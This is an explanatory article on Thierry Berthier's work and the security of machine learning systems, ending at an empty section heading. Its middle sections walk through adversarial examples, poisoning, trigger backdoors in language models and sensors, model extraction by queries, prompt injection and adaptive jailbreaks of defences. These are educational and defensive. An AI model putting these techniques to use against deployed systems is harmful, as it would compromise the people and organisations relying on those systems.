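# Thierry Berthier on the security of AI systems and adversarial attacks

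## Who Thierry Berthier is and how he links AI with cybersecurity

Thierry Berthier is a French mathematician and cyberdefence researcher who writes and lectures on artificial intelligence (AI), drones and military robots. He has taught mathematics at the University of Limoges, worked with a cyberdefence research chair at Saint-Cyr, the French army's academy for officers, and led a group on security, AI and robotics at Hub France IA, a French association whose working groups bring together companies, public bodies and researchers to share problems and methods. He studies how people use AI to attack and defend computer networks. He also studies the security of AI itself, which covers how someone might deliberately make an AI system fail, leak information or misbehave, and what its owners can do about it.

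### Roles and their dates

The published biographies of Berthier disagree about his posts, and most are undated. The oldest is probably *Cyber security*, an interview on the website of his university, the University of Limoges. It introduces him as a lecturer in mathematics and a researcher with the Saint-Cyr chair. He mentions the Vinci hoax of November 2016 while describing his latest study, so the interview probably dates from the months after it. Someone had circulated false financial news about Vinci, a construction group, and its shares lost more than 18% of their value within four minutes. Berthier told the university that he was interested in malware (malicious software), programs that slip into a system to take data out of it, and methods for detecting false data automatically. He said the chair studied the technical, legal and geopolitical sides of attacks, as well as the psychology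 of the attackers. He came to the subject through intruders and false data, and both still influence what he says about AI.

London Speaker Bureau, an agency that books lecturers, adds in its undated profile, *Thierry Berthier*, that he has a doctorate in mathematics (cryptography and number theory), wrote a book on digital traces, and co-founded Aletheion, a cybersecurity start-up where he was chief technical officer. The profile also lists him as co-leader of a "Sécurité – Intelligence Artificielle" group at Hub France IA.

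The firmest date for Berthier's later posts is 2021. In *Combat de haute intensité, unités robotisées et cybersécurité*, a talk whose slides quote a press item of 26 June 2021, he listed three: head of the "Sécurité - Intelligence Artificielle - Robotique" group at Hub France IA; scientific director of Drones4Sec, a European trade federation for security drones; and associate researcher at CREC, the Saint-Cyr research centre. Polytechnique Insights' profile *Thierry Berthier*, also undated, lists much the same roles but omits Limoges. The speaker agency's text omits Drones4Sec and leaves robotics out of the group's name, which suggests, though this is a guess, that it is older than the talk. Hub France IA also co-leads a different group, described in its *AI Security*, which was launched by Campus Cyber, the French centre that brings companies and public bodies together on cybersecurity.

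In *Le combat haute intensité*, a March 2022 paper on an army website, Berthier (2022) used only the CREC title, above a notice that the text is not an official position of the army. Later sources are mostly press articles. Atlantico's *Thierry Berthier*, his author page on a French news and commentary site, listed 60 articles in the summer of 2026, including a recent one on the Chinese model Kimi K3. The biography on that page still places him at Limoges and at the Saint-Cyr chair, and names the defence company Thales and the IT services company Sogeti as the chair's partners. It mentions neither Hub France IA nor Drones4Sec. The articles show that he is active, but the biography looks like old text that nobody has revised, so it is weak evidence that he holds either post today.

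### Models, training, safety and security

An AI system is software, together with its data and connections, that includes at least one model learned from data. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a record of network traffic, and returns an output, such as a label or a score. A program sets the parameters during training. It runs the model on many examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the error stops shrinking. Developers test the trained model on examples held back from training, then put it to use in a phase called inference. In most systems, the parameters stay fixed from then on.

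A reviewer can read an ordinary program's rules line by line, but an AI model's rules are spread across parameters that a reader sees only as numbers. Those rules also depend on training examples that may have come from strangers. Both facts give attackers openings that older software did not.

Safety concerns failures that happen without an attacker, and security concerns failures that an attacker causes. If a model that monitors a company's network misses an intrusion because the company reorganised its servers last week and the new layout is unfamiliar to the model, that is a safety failure. It is a security failure if the model misses the intrusion because the intruder spent a month feeding it misleading traffic, although the missed alert looks the same in both cases. The French word *sécurité* can translate either term, so a French group or lecture with *sécurité* in its title may deal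 with both.

Berthier gave a good example of the first kind in his Limoges interview. Citing an article he wrote on AI in defence, he warned that autonomous systems activated in sequence could "get into resonance" and become unstable without human supervision, to the point of causing a crisis or a conflict. He was describing automatic systems that react to one another, each response setting off the next faster than a person can step in. This can happen without an attacker, but someone could also start such a chain on purpose, for instance with a false signal, which would make the instability a security problem. Berthier does not make that connection in the interview, though his work on market hoaxes, in which one false message moves a whole market, is closely related.

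### AI that defends, AI that attacks and AI under attack

AI and cybersecurity meet in three ways: AI can protect a computer system, be attacked itself, or help someone attack a system. A set of French course slides that CyberTalk (2022) put online in *Panorama Cybersécurité & robotique 2022* uses these three categories as headings: *l'IA en défense*, *l'IA attaquée*, *l'IA attaquante*. The slides include a link to Hub France IA and several of Berthier's themes, such as market hoaxes and "architectures" of fabricated data, but they name no author, so their wording cannot count as his. The evidence for how Berthier himself links the two fields is the speaker agency's description of his Hub France IA group, which works on the security of AI and on what AI brings to cybersecurity. This description has only two categories and does not separate the defender's uses of AI from the attacker's.

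The scheme also appears outside his circle. Slides from the engineering school Télécom Paris (2024) present AI as one more tool, though an extremely powerful one, for both attackers and defenders, and cover the cybersecurity of AI under a separate heading. That heading includes techniques such as homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add two encrypted numbers and obtain the encrypted sum without reading either number.

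Berthier explains the defensive use of AI most plainly in an undated interview with Silicon Luxembourg, a business and technology outlet. Older security software compares activity with a database of known threats, which by definition doesn't include new attacks. The systems Berthier describes instead learn a network's normal functioning from millions of elementary events and reduce these to about a dozen warnings of serious threats. This method is called anomaly detection. The model gives each event a higher score the further it departs from what was usual during training, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

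The volume of network events makes false alarms hard to limit. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, nearly all of them harmless. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand will produce about a thousand false alarms daily. To get down to a dozen alerts, it must flag no more than about one event in 83,000 and still catch the real intrusion. Raising the threshold cuts the false alarms but lets more attacks through. Berthier gives no rate for either kind of error, so the interview supports the principle but gives little evidence of performance. The same is true of Silicon Luxembourg's remark that a system of this type could detect and block leaks like those behind WikiLeaks. Someone who copies documents in bulk leaves an unusual pattern, but someone who copies a few each day may not. Such products did exist, and the CyberTalk slides list Darktrace and Splunk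 among the suppliers of what the trade calls user behaviour analytics.

Berthier told Silicon Luxembourg that hackers had recently begun to use AI to industrialise attacks and evade defences. His example is malware with a learning component. Ordinary malware may carry a timer or a fixed condition, such as a date, but a learned component could let the program observe the machine it has infected and choose the moment when an attack is most likely to succeed. He added that attribution, or establishing who was responsible, becomes harder because the AI can cover its tracks. When Silicon Luxembourg writes that hackers "include malwares in the statistical learning units", it must mean that the learning units are in the malware, because the same sentence describes the result as an intelligent piece of malware. Taken literally, the phrase would mean planting malicious code inside somebody's model,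 which would be an attack on AI. Nothing else in the interview concerns attacks on models.

Berthier names no case of such malware. In the Limoges interview he was more cautious, describing automatic attacks as a future risk to think about and insisting that a group of people with resources and motives is always behind an attack. The two statements are broadly compatible if people set the aim and software chooses when to attack. The Luxembourg interview is undated, so it is unclear whether he changed his mind. By 2022 Berthier had applied the idea to warfare, writing in *Le combat haute intensité* that robots on the battlefield bring new cyber risks and that an enemy will use AI to exploit them systematically and at high speed.

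Later events support Berthier's general claim better than his example. *IA & cybersécurité* (2026), a note from the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, responded to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is very capable of finding and exploiting flaws in software, browsers and operating systems. Such a model helps attackers find a way in, a step that Berthier's example leaves out. Attackers have also become faster. Saillofest (2026), in *L'IA fait changer d'échelle les menaces cyber*, reports that the delay between the publication of a flaw and its confirmed exploitation was nearly 70 times shorter in 2026 than in 2018, and that criminals need less than 30 minutes to spread through a network once they are inside. These figures alone are not enough to tell how much of the acceleration comes from AI and how much from better organised crime.

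Berthier has followed the same shift. In September 2026 he wrote Atlantico's *25 ans après le 11 septembre, les acteurs non-étatiques et autres groupes*, about armed groups that use generative models to develop software and design weapons faster. In its main example, a cell probably linked to the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement, used Anthropic's model Claude. Here too, the attackers use AI as a tool and want the model to work.

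An attack on an AI system aims to make it fail or to extract something it should protect. An attacker may tamper with the training data, alter an input so that the model misreads it, or query the model until it reveals what it learned from. Campus Cyber's wiki carries an overview of such weaknesses from the DGA, the French defence procurement agency, which matches the attacks with the people who could carry them out: those who supply or label the data, those who supply a ready-trained model, and those who can query the model in service. The overview sets ordinary cybersecurity aside but acknowledges the obvious connections. The CNIL (2022), the French data protection authority, likewise holds that machine learning creates risks that conventional information systems do not have and enlarges the "attack surface", the sum of the points at which an attacker can try something. *Cybersécurité des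 systèmes d'intelligence artificielle*, from the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, instead defines the cybersecurity of an AI system by analogy with that of other systems. These views are compatible. A thief can steal a model from a badly protected server like any other file, but can also copy much of its behaviour by asking it enough questions, even if the server is secure.

The three categories overlap. The network detector, for example, is both a defence and a model, which makes it a possible target. If an intruder is already active while the detector is learning what is normal, it learns to treat the intrusion as normal and raises no alert for similar traffic later. Berthier does not make this point in his interview with Silicon Luxembourg, but it follows directly from the mechanism he describes there. A defender who adds AI to a network must therefore protect the AI too. French military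 writers have begun to raise a similar question. Theatrum Belli's *Repenser la cybersécurité à l'ère de l'IA de défense* asks what happens when an enemy attacks the AI system itself, through its model, its training data or its inferences in real time.

Berthier does treat AI as a target elsewhere. The speaker agency lists the security of artificial intelligence among his lecture subjects. In a passage of *Le combat haute intensité*, he describes an attack by thousands of naval drones in which both sides try to act on, exploit and outwit each other's algorithms in real time, faster than humans can react. AI is used to attack and defend, and is itself attacked, within the same few minutes, though he does not explain there how either side would reach the other's algorithms.

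### Talks, interviews and articles as evidence

Berthier's views on these matters are recorded mainly in slides, interviews and press commentary, which vary widely in their value as evidence. Interviews record his position, but only after editing. In Silicon Luxembourg's article, the journalist quotes Berthier on the detector but mostly paraphrases him on the malware, so the muddled sentence about learning units may not be his. Neither that interview nor the one from Limoges includes measurements or references that would let a reader check a technical claim.

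Because press commentary carries a date, it helps show what Berthier thought and when. The articles on his Atlantico page cover topics as varied as Chinese models, the energy needs of AI and the use of chatbots to contest traffic fines. That range is normal for a commentator whom editors call on when AI is in the news, and it means the articles are more often evidence of his opinions than of his research.

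In the 2022 paper, Berthier makes a sustained argument in his own words. Its notes cite earlier specialist work, including a May 2019 article in the *Revue Défense Nationale*, a French defence journal, and a paper with five co-authors for a 2019 conference on AI in defence. Both concern the autonomy of armed robots and the power they add to a fighting unit, and neither title mentions attacks on models.

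Slides are the hardest sources to use because they show which subjects a speaker chose and in what order, but leave out the argument made in the talk. The first half of the 2021 presentation gives definitions and formulas in full, but most of the second half, on the cybersecurity of light drones, consists of headings. One heading mentions fourteen specific risks, R01 to R14, with no text to explain them. A reader who wants the reasoning behind the headings has to look for it in the only reference at the end, a 2021 doctoral thesis on cybersecurity risk assessment for unmanned aircraft.

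## How machine learning systems are attacked, and Berthier's account of it

In his interviews with Silicon Luxembourg and the University of Limoges, Berthier discusses how AI helps defenders and hackers but does not explain how anyone would attack a model. No such attack appears in the 2026 headlines on his Atlantico page either. The outline of the anonymous course slides that CyberTalk put online includes *l'IA attaquée*, but no slide describes an attack on a model.

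Berthier lectures on AI security, so these gaps are weak evidence of what he knows, but the explanation of how attacks work has to come from other researchers. His early interest in false data is the closest link between his work and these attacks. Poisoning training data exploits a developer's trust in the data's source, just as the false press release in the Vinci hoax exploited investors' trust in its source. Berthier does not draw this comparison in the Limoges interview.

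An attacker can act during a model's training or after its deployment. The DGA overview follows that order, beginning with attacks that modify the training data. The CNIL instead separates "infection", which includes poisoning, from "manipulation". Manipulation includes evasion (the use of adversarial examples), denial of service, and reprogramming, in which crafted inputs make a model perform a task its owner never intended. Hub France IA's *Analyse des attaques sur les systèmes de l'IA* (2025) uses poisoning, evasion and oracle attacks as its main headings.

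### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a trained model gives the wrong answer. The attacker does not change the model itself. Tredan and Leleux (2025), in *Exemples adversariaux, etc*, trace the idea to a 2014 conference paper by Szegedy and colleagues. SIGAPP France's *Atelier Pratique 3* (2026), a set of workshop slides, lists face recognition, spam filters and self-driving vehicles as possible targets.

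The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Take a spam filter that turns each message into 1,000 numbers, x₁ to x₁₀₀₀. Training has given each number a weight, and the filter multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

The filter delivers a message if its score is above zero and blocks it if the score is below. Suppose a spam message scores -3. The spammer raises every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change raises the score by 0.01 times the absolute value of the weight. If the average absolute weight is 0.5, the score rises by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5, from -3 to +2. The filter then delivers the message, although no input has changed by more than 0.01.

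The attack's effect depends heavily on the number of inputs. With ten inputs instead of 1,000, the same attack would move the score by only 0.05. *Apprentissage robuste*, by Martinez, Diarrassouba and Poyer, links the weakness to high dimension, the large number of quantities that determine the model's boundaries. SIGAPP France attributes it to models learning statistical correlations without understanding meaning. This is true but doesn't fully explain the weakness, because a filter with ten inputs also lacks understanding, yet the attack moves its score far less.

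The direction of the changes also matters. If the spammer tossed a coin to decide whether each input went up or down by 0.01, most of the changes would cancel out. With every weight at plus or minus 0.5, the typical shift would be about 0.16, far below the 3 points needed. A developer who tests the filter with random noise will therefore find it very stable, even though an attacker can still defeat it. The Chaire SAIDA, a French research chair supported by the DGA and several defence companies, warned in 2021 that "Robustness gives a false sense of Security", using "robustness" to mean working as expected under innocuous disturbances.

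A neural network behaves almost linearly over a small enough change in its input. For each pixel of an image, the attacker computes whether making it brighter or darker pushes the network towards the wrong answer, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and argued that it works because of this near-linear behaviour. In an example from Martinez and colleagues, a change invisible to the human eye makes a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

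The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the weights and can set every input freely. An attacker who lacks the weights can train a substitute model on similar data and attack that, because an example that fools one model often fools another. Limited control over the inputs is harder to overcome. Someone editing an image file controls every pixel, but a sticker on a real sign has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, and a spammer can add only whole words to a message.

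Prompt injection is a related attack on language models that needs no calculation. The attacker, who again controls only the input, writes instructions into a web page or an email that the model will later read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. *AI & cybersecurity*, the English edition of a note by the French advisory council Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, lists prompt injection among the new attacks specific to AI systems.

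### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. For example, a detector might take a single reading from a network, such as the volume of outgoing traffic. Its developers have 100 normal readings with a mean of 10 and a set of hostile readings with a mean of 30. They set the alarm threshold midway between the two means, at 20.

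An attacker now adds 25 false readings to the data, each with a value of 30 and labelled "normal". The mean of the supposedly normal readings becomes (100 × 10 + 25 × 30) / 125 = 14, and the threshold moves to (14 + 30) / 2 = 22. A hostile reading of 21, which would have raised an alarm before, now passes. The program calculated correctly, so a review of its code would find nothing wrong.

The attacker does not always need access to the labels. If the detector relearns "normal" from the traffic it has let through, the attacker can send 25 readings of 19, each below the threshold, and retraining raises the threshold to 20.9. The next batch can then be slightly higher. Berthier's network detector is vulnerable to the same attack if it keeps learning while in service.

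The volume of data gives his detector some protection, because the effect of false readings on an average depends on their share of the data. The example has 25 false readings to 100 genuine ones. At that ratio, an attacker facing a million genuine events would need 250,000 false ones, which somebody might notice. A few extreme values could have the same effect. Four false readings of 130 would push the threshold in the example to 22.3, but such values are easy to spot and remove. The developers could also replace the mean with the median, the middle value when all the readings are put in order. In the example, the middle value is still a genuine reading after the 25 false ones are added, so the threshold would barely move.

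French officials already treat poisoning as a threat to systems in use. *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), a review of the threat in 2025 by CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team, covers poisoning among attacks that target AI systems and lists its purposes as altering data and spreading disinformation.

### Backdoors

In ordinary computing, a backdoor is a hidden way into a machine, but in a model it is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Attackers usually plant it by poisoning. Unlike an attacker who shifts a threshold, they want the model to otherwise keep working normally, so that nobody looks for a fault.

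The spam filter can show why this is possible if we give it one more input, which equals 1 when a message contains a certain nonsense word and 0 otherwise. No genuine message contains the word, so genuine messages don't affect its weight during training. The attacker adds a few spam messages that contain the word and are labelled "legitimate". To fit them, training gives the word a large positive weight, say 10. A spam message that would have scored -3 then scores +7 if the spammer includes the word. The developers' test messages never contain it, so the filter's measured accuracy does not change.

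Adding more genuine messages would not fix this filter, because none of them contains the trigger word and so none would lower its weight. An attacker who plants a backdoor may need only enough examples for the model to learn the trigger, whereas one who shifts an average needs a number of examples that grows in proportion to the dataset.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported this pattern in a large experiment on language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on amounts of text proportional to their size, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began like an ordinary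 document, continued with a trigger phrase, and ended in random word fragments. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and write normally otherwise.

The attack did not work reliably with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size tested. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control some fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The result contradicts that assumption within the range tested. It does not show whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models, or for a backdoor more useful to an attacker than one that produces gibberish, such as one that writes unsafe code. The attacker still has to get the documents past any filtering the developer applies.

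The result fitted what other researchers had noticed in the laboratory. A month earlier, Nouyrigat (2025) had reported in *I.A. La faille* that they were surprised by how easily they could poison and hijack new models.

The second experiment used a physical object as the trigger. *SHM*, from CEA-List, a French public research institute for digital systems, concerns structural health monitoring. In this technique, sensors send waves or vibrations through a rail, a bridge or a piece of industrial equipment, and a model uses the signals to find defects. The team fitted a metal plate with piezoelectric sensors, which convert vibration into electrical signals, and trained a neural network to estimate the position and size of defects in the plate. During training, they associated a particular pattern in the signals with a wrong answer. An object placed on the plate produced this pattern.

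A physical trigger is harder to use than a digital one because the object and the defect both disturb the waves and the two disturbances interact, so the trigger does not simply add a fixed mark to the defect's signal. The attack still succeeded in more than 80% of cases with the real object, and in more than 90% when the team applied the trigger digitally. The network performed as usual on normal data, but with the trigger present it could miss a real defect or treat a critical one as benign.

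CEA-List calls this the world's first experimental demonstration of its kind. The team presented preliminary results in Paris on 17 September 2025, at the Workshop on Machine Learning Security's *Adversarial Threats on Real Life Learning Systems* (2025), and has since consolidated them. The demonstration used a metal plate in a laboratory, and a bridge in wind and traffic would produce much noisier signals. An attacker would also need access to the training data beforehand and to the structure itself to place the object. Getting both would be hard for an outsider but easier for a maintenance contractor.

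The two experiments are relevant to Berthier's case for detectors that learn, but not to his main claim to Silicon Luxembourg, that hackers use AI to industrialise their attacks and evade defences. An owner of such a detector no longer depends on a database of known threats, but has to trust the training data instead. The CEA-List model passed its normal checks while missing what it was meant to find. It was a defect monitor, not a network monitor, but owners install both to catch rare and serious events.

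The language model study also qualifies Berthier's remark in the Limoges interview that a group with resources and motives is always behind an attack. An attacker still needs a motive, but writing 250 documents takes very little money. Both experiments partly support his 2022 prediction that opposing forces will try to exploit each other's algorithms. They show that an attacker can exploit a model by preparing the attack during training, whereas Berthier had in mind a contest in real time.

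### Oracle attacks

In an oracle attack, the attacker queries a trained model to learn about its training data or to copy it. ARCSI's *Lundicyber 76 Compte rendu*, the minutes of a talk at a French information security association, describes attackers who choose their queries carefully and analyse the answers to reveal confidential data or rebuild parts of the training set.

An attacker could copy the original spam filter with exactly 1,000 queries if it returned its scores. A query in which x₁ is 1 and every other input is 0 returns the score w₁, and repeating this for each input gives all the weights. The attacker can then calculate the adversarial change of 0.01 per input offline, without sending the filter any more suspicious queries. If the filter returns only "delivered" or "blocked", the attacker has to search for messages close to the boundary, which is still possible but takes many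 more queries. This exact method doesn't work on a neural network, so attackers usually collect many queries and responses and train a copy on them.

Attacks on training data exploit the fact that a model is often more confident about examples it was trained on than about similar new ones. If a hospital's model is unusually confident about one patient's record, that suggests the record was in its training data, and that alone may disclose an illness. Language models can also repeat their training text word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of such passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, some containing people's names, telephone numbers and email addresses.

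An intruder can also query Berthier's network detector, although nobody designed it for that. If the intruder can tell which actions trigger a response, they can search for the threshold by halving the interval with each probe. If the threshold lies between 0 and 40, six probes are enough to locate it to within one unit, but every probe above the threshold raises an alarm.

### How well the defences hold

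The best-established defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it the right answers to the altered inputs. In the spam filter, the largest shift an attacker can cause in the score equals the size of the change multiplied by the sum of the absolute weights. Shrinking all the weights to 40% of their size would not help. The largest shift would fall from 5 to 2, but the spam message's score would also shrink, from -3 to -1.2, and the attack would still succeed. The training has to move weight from the many weak clues to a few strong ones. The filter then loses whatever the weak clues contributed, so it usually becomes less accurate on ordinary messages.

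Adversarial training helps but does not solve the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Centric Analyses* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy under attack, a record at the time, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. That figure applies only to changes below a fixed size, and a real attacker can make larger ones.

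Defences for language models have done worse against attackers who know about them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had tested attacks designed before the defences existed. The team adapted its attacks to each defence and got through most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

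Oracle attacks are easier to hinder. An operator can limit the number of queries, round the scores or return only a label. A developer can also add calibrated noise during training, a technique called differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the finished model. This mathematically bounds what an attacker can learn about one person, although stronger protection generally makes the model less accurate.

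To guard against backdoors, developers can check where their data came from, search it for odd patterns, or inspect the trained model for signs of a trigger. Testing on clean data is not enough, because a backdoored model can still perform normally on it, as CEA-List's did. A physical trigger is harder to find because the pattern it leaves in the signals changes with the defect it hides. CEA-List is still developing and evaluating defences for such systems and describes the field as largely unexplored.

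## Drones and military robots as targets

In his 2021 talk *Combat de haute intensité, unités robotisées et cybersécurité*, Berthier begins with a way to measure how intense a fight is, then discusses light aerial drones. The slides are on the website of AFIA, the French association for artificial intelligence.

### A measure of combat with a cyber dimension

"High-intensity combat" is a vague term in the same way as "big data", Berthier wrote in his 2022 paper, and nobody can speak of high intensity without a scale. To build one, Berthier draws an imaginary cube of volume V around the fighting and chooses a period of time, T. A list of N numbers, the activity vector (a₁, …, a_N), records everything that happens in the cube during that period. The first numbers count physical actions, such as shells fired, and later ones cover electromagnetic, cyber and information operations. A second list,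 the power vector (p₁, …, p_N), gives each kind of action a weight. The "energy" E of the combat is the weighted sum, and its intensity I is the energy per unit of volume and time:

E = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + p_N a_N

I = E / (V × T)

A second version, J, replaces the volume with the area of the cube's projection onto a flat surface.

Suppose a cube with sides of 2 km contains four hours of fighting. Berthier gives no weights, so the ones below are invented.

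| Activity | Number | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle rounds fired | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Mortar shells fired | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Drones launched | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Cyberattacks | 2 | 50 | 100 |

The energy is 640 and the volume is 8 km³, so I = 640 / (8 × 4) = 20 per cubic kilometre per hour. Cyberattacks account for about 3.1 of that. Berthier calls such a share a "categorical" intensity and would calculate one for each kind of weapon, such as artillery, ground robots, aerial drones and electronic warfare, to see which dominates.

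The result depends heavily on choices the analyst makes first. Giving a cyberattack a weight of 200 instead of 50 raises the intensity from 20 to about 29, although the fighting is the same. Measuring the same events in a cube with sides of 4 km lowers it from 20 to 2.5. Berthier suggests two historical battles as test cases, Gergovia (52 BC) in a square with sides of 5 km and Borghetto (1796) in one with sides of 40 km. The second square has 64 times the area, and this difference could easily affect the intensity more than the fighting does. He does not calculate the intensity of either battle.

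In the talk, Berthier also offers a "hypercube" with a fourth axis for cyber. An extra axis makes some sense, because a person attacking a drone's control link may be in another country, far outside the cube. But he gives the axis no unit, so nobody can calculate the hypercube's volume. By 2022 he had dropped the axis, and cyber remained only as entries in the activity vector.

A simple sum also ignores the main reason to attack a robot's software, which is to take control of the robot. If one of the two cyberattacks lets the enemy take over 15 of the 20 drones, the energy is still 640. Berthier allows for interactions of this kind in a non-linear version, where an operator F transforms the activities before they are weighted, but he does not define F. He asserts in the talk that robots' cybersecurity and level of autonomy together decide whether an operation succeeds. That may well be true,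 but the measure as he presents it cannot be used to test the claim.

### The weaknesses of light drones

In the second half of the slides, Berthier distinguishes between the drone as a target and the drone as a means of attack, and he names five attacks in his headings. The drone is clearly the target in two of them, where someone reads and deletes its flight files or disturbs its hovering with false GPS signals. It is more likely the weapon in two others, where a drone acts as "BotMaster", the controller of a group of hijacked computers, or someone takes over a network of connected light bulbs. It could be either in the fifth, the hijacking of open networks to neutralise devices.

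A short section on cyber risk in his 2022 paper fills some of the gaps. The table sorts the weaknesses described in the two documents by target.

| Target | 2021 talk | 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link and networks | Hijacking of open networks (victim unclear) | Attack through the link to the remote pilot |
| Satellite navigation | False GPS signals during hovering | Deceived sensors, with no mention of GPS |
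| On-board software and data | Access to flight files and their deletion | Exploitation of a swarm's internal rules |
| Learned model | Nothing | Deception of machine learning or computer vision through the sensors |

A hovering drone compares the position its satellite receiver calculates with the position it should hold, and corrects any difference. If false signals shift the calculated position 5 metres to the east, the autopilot, working correctly on false data, flies the drone 5 metres to the west. *Detectings attacks on UAVS*, an article from the engineering school Télécom SudParis, describes how an attacker can steer a drone indirectly in this way by transmitting on the satellites' frequency. It credits the Iranian army with capturing an American stealth drone by this method in 2011.

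None of the headings concerns a learned model, and in the text of the slides the words "intelligence artificielle" appear only in the name of the working group that Berthier led. Some of the fourteen risks he left unnamed may have involved models, and he may have raised the subject aloud, but the slides are half about measuring combat and half about ordinary cybersecurity. The thesis they cite, *Cybersecurity risk assessment for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Tran, 2021), also concerns cybersecurity. It offers one method for finding attack scenarios and countermeasures in an existing drone system, and another that adds cybersecurity to SORA, a well-known risk assessment for drone flights that had covered only safety.

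Five years later, French specialists still left the AI model out of their drone security tests. Campus Cyber's *Plan de tests & analyses de sécurité sur les drones* (2026) sets out five categories of tests for civilian drones: wireless interfaces, communication protocols, software interfaces, physical access, and behaviour under jamming or attempted takeover. A working group drew it up with two consumer drones at hand, but did not manage to complete the tests or carry them all out. The plan lists bad decisions in flight and lost targets among the consequences of a disturbed sensor, but it has no test for a camera that works perfectly and passes the model a misleading pattern.

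Berthier covers the learned model in one sentence of the 2022 paper and says more about swarms. Each drone in a swarm can follow three simple rules, which the computer scientist Craig Reynolds described in 1986: keep a minimum distance from your neighbours, match their heading and speed, and stay near the middle of the group. An enemy who knows the first rule can send a few of its own drones into the swarm. The nearest members move away, their neighbours follow, and the whole swarm changes course. If all the drones attack the target they rate most valuable, a single decoy can draw every one of them. Programmers write such rules by hand, so these attacks do not need a learned model. A good decoy is also not an adversarial example, since it would fool a human observer too.

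Berthier advises a defender to send "agent provocateur" drones into an attacking swarm, watch how it reacts, and work out its algorithms from that. This advice is closer to research on attacks against AI, since it works like an oracle attack with intruding drones in place of queries. It also partly explains how one side could reach the other's algorithms in the naval battle he imagines in the same paper. He reports no trial of the idea, and a swarm on its way to a target would leave very little time for experiments.

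### Why the learned model matters more

Adversarial examples pose little threat to a drone under full remote control, because the pilot looks at the images. But *IA et robotique* (Perrot, 2026) describes drones in Ukraine and the Strait of Hormuz that rely less on a pilot. People still often program their actions, but automatic image recognition increasingly triggers them, and the drone itself then opens fire. Patrick Perrot, a general in the Gendarmerie, a French police force with military status, divides a robot into sensing, action and control. He sees the greatest progress in control, where decisions learned in training are replacing programmed rules. In his view, this shifts the vulnerability to the systems that perceive, interpret and decide, and makes a robot's autonomy the attacker's preferred entry point. He names no attack of this kind on a military robot. He cites a Ukrainian defence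 ministry figure of 22,000 missions by autonomous ground robots in three months, but warns that reliable numbers are hard to find.

Ordinary electronic attacks are one reason for the change. The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, noted in a 2026 report on drones that robots must act more and more autonomously where the enemy jams almost all radio and satellite signals. A drone that navigates and finds targets by itself no longer needs the pilot's link or GPS, which removes two of the weaknesses in the table. But it then depends on its cameras and its model, so protecting it from the first two kinds of attack leaves it more exposed to the last.

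Berthier's scale of autonomy starts at L0, where a person does everything by remote control. At L3 the robot finds a target but fires only after a person authorises it. At L4 it decides to fire by itself, although a supervisor can switch it off. Berthier sees very little military interest in L5, where nobody can switch the robot off. Human authorisation at L3 is a safeguard if an altered image makes the model mistake a bus for a tank, because someone can look at the picture and refuse. It is much weaker if the attacker hides a tank, because the robot then proposes no target for the supervisor to review.

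Valentin Aubert, who chairs a French commission on dual-use innovation, argues in the Theatrum Belli article that armies should treat an attack on a defence AI model as a cyberattack. He starts from ANSSI's definition of a cyberattack as an event meant to compromise one or more computer systems for malicious ends. He argues that attacks on models and conventional intrusions both aim to steal information, falsify it or put a system out of service, and that they exploit the same weaknesses. His examples include poisoned training data that make a model confuse friend with foe, and altered sensor images that make it mistake a missile for a civil aircraft or an airliner for a threat. The question is becoming practical for the French army, which plans to deploy Pendragon, a force of robots coordinated by a collective AI, by 2027.

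The argument from aims is convincing. ANSSI's definition does not require anyone to break into a network, so a printed pattern that blinds a detector can fall under it. The claim about identical weaknesses is unconvincing, because a conventional intruder needs a flaw in the code, a stolen password or a careless user, while an adversarial example can work on a system that has none of these. Aubert blurs this difference in one of his illustrations, where he cites a former US Air Force official's warning that one faulty line among the millions in a fighter's software could let a small country disable the aircraft. That is an ordinary software problem.

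Classifying a misread image as a possible cyberattack matters mostly because somebody must then report it, look for an attacker and restore the system. Aubert proposes specialised monitoring centres that could tell a technical fault from a targeted attack, and retraining on reliable data afterwards. He accepts that the usual cybersecurity framework would not be enough and adds defences specific to AI, such as filtering inputs, training with altered examples and using other AI systems to monitor for odd predictions. He gives no figures for how well these defences work.

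### What happens to the attack outdoors

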